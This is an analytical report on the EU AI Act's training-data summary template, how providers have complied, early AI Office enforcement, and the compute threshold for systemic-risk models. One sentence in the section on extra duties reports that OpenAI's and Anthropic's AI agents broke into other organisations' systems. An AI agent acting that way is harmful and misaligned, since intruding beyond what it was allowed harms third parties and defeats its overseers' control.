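Industry got most of what it wanted in the final template. According to the AI Office's slides, companies did not want to disclose algorithms and model architecture, individual works and web addresses, specific ways of treating data, the exact composition of the data, or legal advice, and the template requires none of these. The main requirement that went against industry's wishes is the domain list, which Bertuzzi counts among the template's most controversial requirements.

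Open Future had worked with the Mozilla Foundation on a more demanding blueprint, which called for exact figures for size and composition and strong transparency about licensed data. For scraped data, it called for a list of the top 5% of domains or 100,000 domains for each type of content. For a text-only crawl of 2 million domains, that would be 100,000 domains, half as many as the Commission requires, but the list was weighted, so readers could have seen which sites mattered most. Warso also expects boilerplate answers, since a company asked how it deals with illegal content could technically comply by replying that it uses appropriate state-of-the-art filters.

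Organisations of authors, performers and publishers were angrier. Six days after the template came out, the recorded-music association IFPI published their *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025). In it, they denied that the template would provide "sufficient" transparency about most of the copyright works that developers use. They asked the Commission to revisit the template, along with the code of practice and guidelines it had issued the same month.

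The Commission answers that Article 53 requires a summary, and that a list of works would go beyond one. That is a reasonable reading of "summary", but it is less clear that the result is "sufficiently detailed" for the people Recital 107 is meant to help. In its FAQ, the Commission promises rightsholders "detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets", but the template requires only general descriptions of private datasets that are not publicly known, and no description of licensed ones.

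The European Parliament has since sided with the rightsholders. Its *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution of 10 March, calls for an itemised list of every protected work that a developer used. If a developer is not fully transparent, Parliament wants courts to presume, under certain conditions, that the developer used the work in question unless it can prove otherwise. Parliament also maintains that merely identifying other people's content does not reveal a trade secret.

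The Parliament's position is convincing for a single work, because the fact that a company copied a particular novel is hardly valuable know-how. It is less convincing for a full list. Copyright covers most of what people write online, so a rival could count the entries from each source and reconstruct much of the training mix, which is the part that developers have the best case for keeping secret. The Parliament suggests that a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property office, could notify rightsholders when a developer has used their work. If the full list stayed with that office, rightsholders could find out whether their work was used without revealing the mix to rivals, but disclosure would then do little for competition.

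### The five aims and paragraph 12

The notice sets out five aims for the summary. It should help copyright holders enforce their rights, and it may help individuals use their rights over personal data. It should let companies that build products on a model judge how diverse the model's data is, so they can guard against discrimination and respect linguistic and cultural diversity. It should also make it easier for researchers to study a model's limitations and risks. The fifth aim, in paragraph 12, is "more transparent and competitive markets". Open Future claims some credit for this list because its proposal included fair competition among the interests at stake.

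In paragraph 12, the Commission says only that transparency "may also contribute" to such markets. Its two examples of useful information are whether a provider trained its model on the outputs of another model, particularly through distillation, and whether it trained on data from users of its own products. This information may help users and companies understand how others have used their data and models, and avoid lock-in, where customers find it too costly to switch supplier.

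The first example could work against newcomers. Distillation is a cheap way to catch up, so followers are more likely than leaders to have to declare that they used a stronger rival's model. That declaration would most benefit the stronger model's owner. Leading developers commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, and a public admission would help them enforce that ban. The disclosure might also show other newcomers which models are good to distill from, but they can learn that by trying a few.

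Information about user data is more helpful to customers. A law firm that learns its chatbot supplier trains on conversations might negotiate or switch suppliers. But the template would not help anyone judge whether user data keeps competitors out. A company that trained on 10,000 conversations and one that trained on 10 billion both answer "yes", although the dispute about feedback loops depends on that difference.

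Only two of the template's twelve numbered sections, on user data and synthetic data, deal directly with these examples. The general section also has a line for the name of any existing model that the provider modified. The template does not mention exclusive licences, which worry competition agencies in the EU, UK and US.

The Commission's test for detail helps explain this. It links each of the other four aims to a right or an existing body of law, such as copyright or data protection, but links competition to neither. A start-up has no general right under EU law to find out where a rival gets its data, so under this test competition alone could hardly justify an extra line in the template.

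The parts of a leading developer's summary most useful to a rival, the named public datasets and the listed domains, are included for other reasons. A newcomer can download the datasets and send its own crawler to the domains, but it would still have to filter and combine the material without knowing how the leading developer did so.

### Who must publish, and by when

Providers that release their models under free and open-source licences must also publish a summary. *Article 53* exempts them only from points (a) and (b), which cover technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model, and that exemption does not apply to the most capable models. DeepSeek and Alibaba must therefore publish summaries for any open-weight models they place on the EU market. If a company modifies someone else's model heavily enough to become a provider, its summary covers only the data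 it added.

A provider must publish the summary by the day it places the model on the market, on its website and wherever else it distributes the model. If it keeps training the model on new data that affects the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They may leave out information that they can't recover, or could recover only with disproportionate effort, as long as they state and justify the gaps.

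Warso objected that this gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini two more years, and that providers might pass off new models as updates of old ones. The first objection matters less now that newer models have replaced those of early 2025. The second still applies because the notice lets a provider that bases a new version on a model already on the market describe only the additional data and refer to the original model's summary. Read literally, the notice would let a company release a model in 2026 built on a base model from early 2025, describe its fine-tuning data, and refer readers to a summary that is not due until August 2027.

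The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The infringement must be intentional or negligent, and the fine must be proportionate, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could be fined up to three times that amount. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but under the European Commission's *Recital 108* it does not assess each work in the data for copyright compliance.

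In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to make it simpler to apply, but did not change this duty, which is in Article 53. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in recruitment or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. It keeps the 2027 deadline for older models in Article 111(3). For small mid-caps, which are firms somewhat larger than SMEs, fines under Article 99 are now capped at the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount. Fines for providers of general-purpose models come under Article 101, which is unchanged, so their cap is still the higher of the percentage and the fixed amount.

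## What providers have published under the EU rule

Most leading AI companies published no summary of their training content for at least five months after the duty took effect. Nearly all have now published at least one, but the summaries are often vague, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still do not appear to list the websites they scraped. The main evidence comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which worked with Mozilla to develop a method for grading the summaries and now keeps a public tally of them.

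### The first six months

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began. Google launched Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral, a French developer, released its 3-series models in early December. None of the three published a completed template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces the passages they published instead. OpenAI published one sentence, which mentioned public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Google listed six kinds of source but named no datasets, crawlers or websites. By signing the EU's code of practice, all three companies had acknowledged the duty to publish a summary.

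Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, report searching for these summaries in January 2026. They checked search engines, model repositories, technical reports and companies' legal pages, starting with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summary from any of them. They found four from smaller developers: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI. Microsoft had posted a similar document for its Phi-4 model without calling it a public summary, and the researchers counted it as a fifth.

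Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that month that they were working to understand the requirements, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Mistral did not respond. The companies had reason to be unsure about the list of scraped domains, because the 10% rule was ambiguous, but that rule affects only one field of the form. They could still have named large public datasets and said whether they trained on users' conversations.

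Open Future suggests two other reasons. The AI Office could not yet enforce the duty, so each company could wait for a rival to publish first. The companies may also have been reluctant to show that they all train on much the same material, namely whatever they can get from the public web. If so, their domain lists would be nearly identical and would reveal no trade secret. Publishing them could still be expensive, since thousands of site owners would learn that the company had copied their pages. Nobody can test this theory until at least two leading developers publish their lists.

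### How the lab grades a summary

The AI Accountability Lab breaks the template down into separate pieces of information and adds questions about the document itself, such as whether it is easy to find, for a total of 242 items. An evaluator scores each item 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight from 1 to 25, which reflects how much the item matters. The lab's *Methodology* gives the example of two items with weights of 25 and 1. A summary that supplied only the first would score 25 out of 26, or 96%, and one that supplied only the second would score 4%.

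Each item counts towards one of two grades. Transparency measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness measures whether people can access and understand it. For scraped domains, the lab grades transparency on whether the provider gives the required list and whether the list is accurate, and usefulness on whether the list is easy to access and whether it is easy to read. All four items have the maximum weight. The lab converts the total points to percentages and assigns letters: 95% earns an A+, 80% a B+, 60% a C+, 50% a C and 40% a D+.

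The researchers chose the weights by judgement, and others might reasonably choose different ones. In the January study, one person scored each summary and a second checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but that is weak evidence that two people working separately would reach the same grades.

A bigger problem is that the lab mostly assumes answers are true. It leaves questions that do not apply out of the total, so a developer that falsely says it scraped nothing could get full marks for that part of the form, while one that admits to scraping but describes it badly loses points.

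A low grade does not prove that a provider broke the law, because the lab gives credit for some optional information, such as naming more domains than the template requires. Mozilla is also not a neutral party, since it had helped design a stricter alternative to the Commission's template. But the lab publishes its items, weights and scores, so a provider that disputes its grade can point to the specific item.

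### From five summaries to eighty

By the middle of 2026, a blogger had collected summaries for eleven models from seven providers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard attributed the absence of Anthropic, Mistral and xAI mostly to timing, since providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. Timing cannot explain the missing summaries for Mistral's 3-series models, which came out four months after the duty began.

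The count of public summaries rose quickly around the start of enforcement. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), dated 7 August, reported 39 summaries and another 20 models that the lab thought needed one. By 2 December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of which the lab had graded, and 46 models with summaries missing.

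The number of published summaries doubled in four months, but the number of missing summaries more than doubled, so there is no sign that providers were catching up. Both numbers depend on how thoroughly the lab searches. They count models rather than companies, and Microsoft alone accounts for 20 of the 80 published summaries. Some of those 20 cover old models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, which do not need a summary yet.

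Of the 46 missing summaries, 14 are Google's, the most of any provider. Anthropic has six, while OpenAI and IBM have four each. Some of these gaps may be lawful. For example, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Accountability Lab accepts that Sol might not need its own if OpenAI built it from Luna without changing it significantly. Google publishes single documents for whole families of models, and the lab objects that this hides differences in how Google trained them.

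The list of missing summaries may also be incomplete. In August the lab complained that it had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and mentioned recent models from Alibaba and Moonshot. By December, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek had published summaries, but Alibaba and Moonshot appeared on neither of the lab's lists.

The summaries are hard to find because the EU has no central register of them. OpenAI's are on a general help page about the AI Act, and the lab came across the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident. Hugging Face published its summary as an interactive web page, and Maynard had to extract the text from the program behind it. A photographer who wants to check ten companies must find each company's summary separately.

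### Which developers score well

Small developers that use open data are near the top of the lab's table, as the grades for selected providers show.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | B+ to A+ |
| Adobe | 1 | C+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA | 2 | C+ to B | C+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
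| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that if small teams can complete the template without being overburdened, well-funded companies can too. The work involved is indeed no excuse, but the template is also easier for small open developers to complete, and they have much less to hide. According to Maynard, the first version of Apertus, the Swiss AI Initiative's model, used no user data, no commercially licensed data and no crawler of its own. Bria AI, which also scores well, trains its 3.2 model only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little information.

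NVIDIA and Adobe are fairer comparisons for the leading laboratories, because they are large companies with commercial products. NVIDIA's summary for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models gets a B for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, while Adobe's for its Firefly image models gets a C+ and a B+. Both are better than anything from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, though only slightly on transparency. NVIDIA may have less reason to be secretive, since it makes most of its money selling chips to other developers.

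Here too, open weights don't predict openness about data. Mistral releases weights and is based in the EU, but gets a C for both transparency and usefulness. DeepSeek also releases weights but gets zero for scraped data, the score the lab gives when a provider leaves an applicable part of the form empty. Microsoft's Phi-4, which also has open weights, gets a D and an F, the lowest grades in the table. Microsoft answered a question about public data by stating that it follows the relevant laws on personal information.

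The August review found vague wording in many summaries. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain methods to filter illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether it used them for the model in question. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some" data up to a stated date. xAI's answer on illegal content did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. The lab also found that no summary mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

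### Apertus and GPT-6 Astra compared

Comparing two summaries part by part shows the differences most clearly. Apertus v1.5 suits a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because, unlike the first Apertus, it has a score for the usefulness of its scraped-data section. The percentage scores come from AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, with transparency first and usefulness second. A dash means the lab had nothing to score.

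| Part of the summary | Apertus v1.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| General information | 68 / 93 | 66 / 90 |
| Public datasets | 100 / 100 | 46 / 7 |
| Private datasets | 100 / – | 34 / 100 |
| Scraped data | 80 / 100 | 73 / 24 |
| User data | 100 / – | 74 / 50 |
| Synthetic and other data | 100 / – | 89 / 70 |
| Data processing | 100 / 100 | 90 / 57 |
| The document itself | 87 / 68 | 85 / 65 |
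| Overall | 86 / 96 | 66 / 47 |

The two summaries score almost the same on general information, such as the provider and model names, and on document quality. OpenAI loses most of its points on data sources.

General information includes the size of the training data, but the answers hardly distinguish one model from another. Maynard found that the answers for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion weights, all fall in the same range, above 10 trillion tokens of text.

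OpenAI scored 7% for the usefulness of its answers on public datasets, which is surprising because the template treats these as the least sensitive source. Google did even worse, with 6% for transparency and zero for usefulness in its Gemini 3 Pro summary. Providers often mention Common Crawl without saying which snapshot they used. The archive publishes new snapshots periodically, so a site owner needs to know which one was used to check whether it contains her pages.

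OpenAI's answer on private datasets is understandable but very incomplete. Apertus gets full marks for transparency and is not scored for usefulness, as is usual when a developer says it used no such data. The same is true of user data.

OpenAI trains on user data. According to Maynard, OpenAI explains in its GPT-5.5 summary that this means data from products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, not logs of interactions with the model. Most people interact with the model through ChatGPT, so they may struggle to see the difference. OpenAI probably gave a similar answer for GPT-6 Astra, since the two summaries' scores are identical for user data and differ by at most four points in any part.

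Among the detailed requirements, the biggest contrast is in scraped data, where OpenAI is seven points behind Apertus for transparency but 76 points behind for usefulness. The lab's scoring weights may explain the difference. The two usefulness items about the domain list are worth 50 of the 83 points available, not counting an optional comments field. A summary with no list but no other faults would get 33 points, just under 40%. With full marks for the comments field, it would get 53 out of 103, or 51%.

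Those figures match the scores of most large providers. Google, Microsoft's newer models, Amazon and Mistral scored 39% (the lab appears to round down), and xAI scored 39% for one model and 51% for another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta scored 24%, which is the total if the description of the crawled websites also earns no usefulness points. In August the lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls. The December scores imply that none of these eight companies had included a usable list in any summary the lab had graded by then.

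Four summaries score 100% for the usefulness of their scraped data: Apertus v1.5, Pleias 1.0, Adobe Firefly and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and 3.5. A readable list of domains would earn that score, so Adobe and NVIDIA may be the first large companies to publish one. The score does not prove that they did, because the lab would also give 100% if it had decided that the list did not apply and had found the other answers good.

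OpenAI seems to do better on naming its crawlers. The names count for more than the domain list in the transparency score, and OpenAI could hardly have reached 73% without some credit for them. Mistral named no crawlers in August and scored 40% or less. A site owner can use robots.txt to block a particular crawler only if she knows its name. Otherwise she has to block all crawlers, including those that put her site into search results.

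However, crawler names do not show which sites a company copied. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' comments to train Claude. The lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary, so Reddit could not have used it to check. Disclosing scraped domains was the main requirement that AI companies failed to keep out of the template, and the leading companies appear not to have met it.

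### The first requests for information

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to impose fines, demand documents, test models, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, reports that the office prefers to start with informal discussions with providers, called "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its formal powers if these fail.

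The AI Office moved to formal requests within about three weeks. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in dealings with the office, dates the first ones to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and gives their title as "Simple request for information". He writes that they were not as simple as the title suggests, and that providers of models with systemic risk received further questions about their extra duties.

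Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal requests about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the companies, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request.

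By that account, the Commission began with companies that had published nothing or had not replied. A provider that had published a poor summary but answered the AI Office's emails might not have received a copyright request at all. Starting there is sensible for a new regulator, because it is easy to prove that a summary is missing. To act against a vague summary, the AI Office would have to decide what "sufficiently detailed" means, and a provider could challenge its interpretation in court. It would be easier to act against a summary that lacks a domain list, since the template expressly requires one.

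The Commission may also think that the duty covers more companies than the lab does. The lab's December list of missing summaries includes models from only 13 companies. Some of the 30 or more companies may have published summaries between August and December, as ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek did, but the Commission has not said whether it had written to those three.

A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one, then a fine if it still does not answer. Inaccurate answers can also lead to a fine. The AI Office can therefore check the summaries in a way the lab cannot, by asking for the records behind a "no" on user data or scraping.

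The AI Office has made little public on training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the office updated the AI Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work. In early December the AI Accountability Lab still described the office as investigating compliance with the summary duty. The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a formal finding against any provider over a summary. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers separate inquiries into safety incidents at AI laboratories.

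## The EU's systemic-risk tier and its compute threshold

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the AI Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", have further duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. A model is presumed to be in this category if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

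These duties mostly address the risk that someone misuses a very capable model or that its developer loses control of it, rather than concentration, even though they fall mainly on leading developers. One criterion, the number of businesses that use a model, relates more closely to concentration, but it matters only when the Commission decides to classify a particular model.

### The two compute thresholds

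The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do a wide range of tasks competently, but its definition includes no compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn written descriptions into images or video.

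The Commission would not treat a model that can only transcribe speech as general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train and meets the criterion. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still qualify if it is versatile enough. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

The Commission chose 10^23 floating-point operations because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. It had proposed a different figure in its public consultation, but some of the models it based that figure on came from universities and non-profits that trained them purely for research. In July 2025, The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at this level and another 126 that might be.

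The 10^25 FLOP threshold is a hundred times higher and is in the law itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", defined in the Act as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above this threshold in April 2025 and two were above 10^26.

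### Estimating a model's compute

For many language models, the Commission accepts the usual rule of thumb, 6 × weights × training tokens (the law calls weights "parameters"). For a model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is just above the threshold. One with 30 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens is well below it:

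6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Training compute | Status under the two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Model A" in the Commission's guidelines | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Below both |
| Smaller Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 5.93 trillion | 2.5 × 10^23 | General-purpose |
| First example | 30 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | General-purpose |
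| Second example | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk |

The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token, but many recent models use only some of them. For a model with 600 billion weights that uses 30 billion for each token and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP when applied to all the weights and 2.7 × 10^24 when applied to those in use. The smaller figure is closer to the number of operations the chips perform, and the legal threshold is based on that number. A very large model can therefore be below the threshold.

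Providers can instead estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, together perform about 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reach 10^25 FLOP in 23 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $11 million, roughly twice what DeepSeek reported for training V3. A well-funded start-up can afford that, though it is a lot of money for a university.

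Providers must include in the total the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data that they do not make public, including examples they discard. If a provider generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. The total excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

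Providers also leave out the compute used to train a "teacher" model for distillation. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion weights writes a trillion tokens for the 30-billion-weight model in the table. Generating text takes about two operations per weight for each token, so this adds 10^24 FLOP and brings the smaller model's total to 3.7 × 10^24. The teacher's own training might have used 10^26 FLOP, but none of that counts. A trailing developer can thus acquire much of a leading model's ability while staying in the lower tier, which helps competition but makes the threshold less useful for identifying dangerous models.

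The estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that its model will meet it. The Commission expects providers to estimate compute before pre-training begins, since they have to reserve chips in advance, so a notification may arrive months before a model's release. In the notification, the provider must give its estimate to two significant figures and explain its method.

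A provider that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep counting the compute it uses. If it trains a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, it uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP and does not have to notify the Commission. If it later uses another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning and synthetic data, the total passes 10^25 and it has two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of pre-training, even after release, as work on the same model.

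Another company that fine-tunes the model does not normally take on these duties. The European Commission regards it as a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model.

When a provider notifies the European Commission of a model, it may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a dangerous model with good filters still poses systemic risk. The filters count only as a way of meeting the duties that apply to such models.

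A provider's best argument against inclusion in the tier is that other models have overtaken its own. The Commission judges "high impact capabilities" by comparing a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so a model that would have led the field in 2023 could fall outside the tier in 2026. This keeps the tier small, but some dangers do not depend on how a model compares with others. For example, a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is just as dangerous after a competitor releases a better one.

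The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII, as reproduced on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what it should consider:

- the number of weights
- the quality or size of the dataset
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost and energy use
- the types of input and output
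- benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools
- the model's reach among businesses
- the number of registered end-users

The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Designation matters because, under the guidelines, providers don't have to notify the Commission of every model that belongs in the upper tier. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the best in the world has high-impact capabilities and so belongs in that tier. But on the Commission's reading, only compute currently triggers the duty to notify, so the Commission or its panel would have to notice the model themselves.

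### The extra duties

Article 55 places four requirements on providers (full text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page). They must evaluate their models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack, since a thief who copied the weights could use them without the developer's safeguards.

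Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office is already using these rules to question OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026.

None of the tier's four obligations requires a provider to publish more about its training data. The tier affects disclosure only for open-source models, whose providers lose their exemption from preparing technical documentation. This documentation covers where the data came from and how the provider selected it, which is more than some providers put in their public summaries. However, the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, and other developers see only the version for companies that build on the model.

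The duties may affect competition. Most newcomers avoid them because their models fall below the threshold. But a newcomer that trains a model to compete with the leaders immediately takes on the cost of evaluations, security and incident reporting, which OpenAI or Google can spread over far more revenue. In its guidelines, the Commission promises "particular consideration", but not an exemption, for companies that had no model in the tier before August 2025.

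### The case for compute as a first filter

A regulator cannot study several hundred models closely, so it needs a quick way to choose which ones to examine. Compute is a single number that the provider can calculate easily, and it combines the size of the model with the amount of data. The provider also knows it before training starts, whereas the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after release, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page.

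Compute also predicts capability reasonably well. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between pre-training compute and model performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only pre-training compute, both because of these relationships and because regulators would otherwise have to measure again after every round of fine-tuning. The EU also counts compute from later stages. This makes more sense now than it did in 2024, because more of the improvement in models comes from those stages, but it requires providers to keep records for as long as they work on a model.

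The strongest argument for the threshold is that it only creates a presumption, which a provider can contest if its model is harmless. The Commission should worry about the models the threshold misses, but the law allows it to designate those separately. Even a quite crude threshold can therefore be useful, provided the Commission has the staff and evidence to make these designations.

### The case against it

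Critics argue that the law should regulate what a model can do, regardless of the technique used to produce it. The think tank CERRE (2025) calls the AI Act's thresholds "unidimensional" and argues that they depart from the technologically neutral approach in the rest of the law. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as the developments undermining the threshold.

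Efficiency is the most damaging of these. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year. A model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 would take 10^25 in 2025 and 5 × 10^24 in 2026. A model with the same abilities and dangers would then fall below the threshold.

The EU counts only compute used to improve a model before deployment, but a deployed model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that reasons for an hour may do better than one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that answers at once, yet only the second model would exceed the threshold.

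The AI Office also relies on providers to report honestly. In November 2026 the Future Society and other groups warned EU leaders in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about compute.

### A rising number of models

The threshold may also catch too many models. Kumar and Manning forecast that by the end of 2028 developers will have released between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165. Their median forecast for models above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that the Biden administration adopted in the US, is 81.

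The forecast starts with the total compute that companies will devote to AI, which it projects to grow about 4.1-fold a year. It assigns 40% of that compute to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, then divides the training compute among large and small models in the proportions found in data from 2017 to 2023. It also assumes a share for the single largest model. If that model took half of all training compute, at most two developers could train one that size; if it took a twentieth, up to 20 could. The forecast expects more developers to reach the largest scale, so it assumes that capability will become less concentrated.

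The number of models that fall under the AI Act could be lower, because the count includes models that nobody sells in the EU, or higher, because the database covers only notable models. The number is likely to grow, and 165 models would be hard to reconcile with a legal test that compares each one with the most advanced models.

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would catch a roughly constant 14 to 16 new models a year, which would appeal to a regulator with limited staff. But a provider would not know in advance whether its model counted, because that would depend on its rivals' secret training runs. A moving threshold could also miss efficient developers. If one company trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^26, and a rival that matched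 that model's capability using 5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall below it.

### Whether the Commission has acted

The Commission has apparently not changed the threshold, which was still 10^25 in the official text as of 27 July 2026. The amendments the EU adopted that month did not change it either. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers the law gives it.

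Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year but lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

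Those priorities seem to be in the wrong order. A higher threshold would reduce the AI Office's workload, but it would also make the Commission rely more on designation, which requires good criteria. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and experts (*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*). The Commission has also mentioned possibly adding further thresholds. That would be better than simply raising the current one, because the Commission could keep 10^25 as a trigger for notification and reserve the heaviest duties for fewer models.

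Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A list of names would reveal little that companies could reasonably call secret, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. Without it, the public cannot tell which models are in the tier, whether any provider has persuaded the Commission to exclude its model, or whether the Commission has ever designated a model below the threshold.

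### Dependence on a few models

One danger of concentration is that many organisations come to depend on the same few models and fail together. Suppose ten hospitals use AI to flag dangerous combinations of drugs, and each system misses one combination in a hundred. If the systems make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten miss a given combination is one in 10^20. If all ten use the same model in the same way, it is one in a hundred. Each hospital's error rate is the same in both cases, so tests of individual hospitals would not reveal the difference. But when the shared model misses a combination, no other hospital is likely to catch the mistake.

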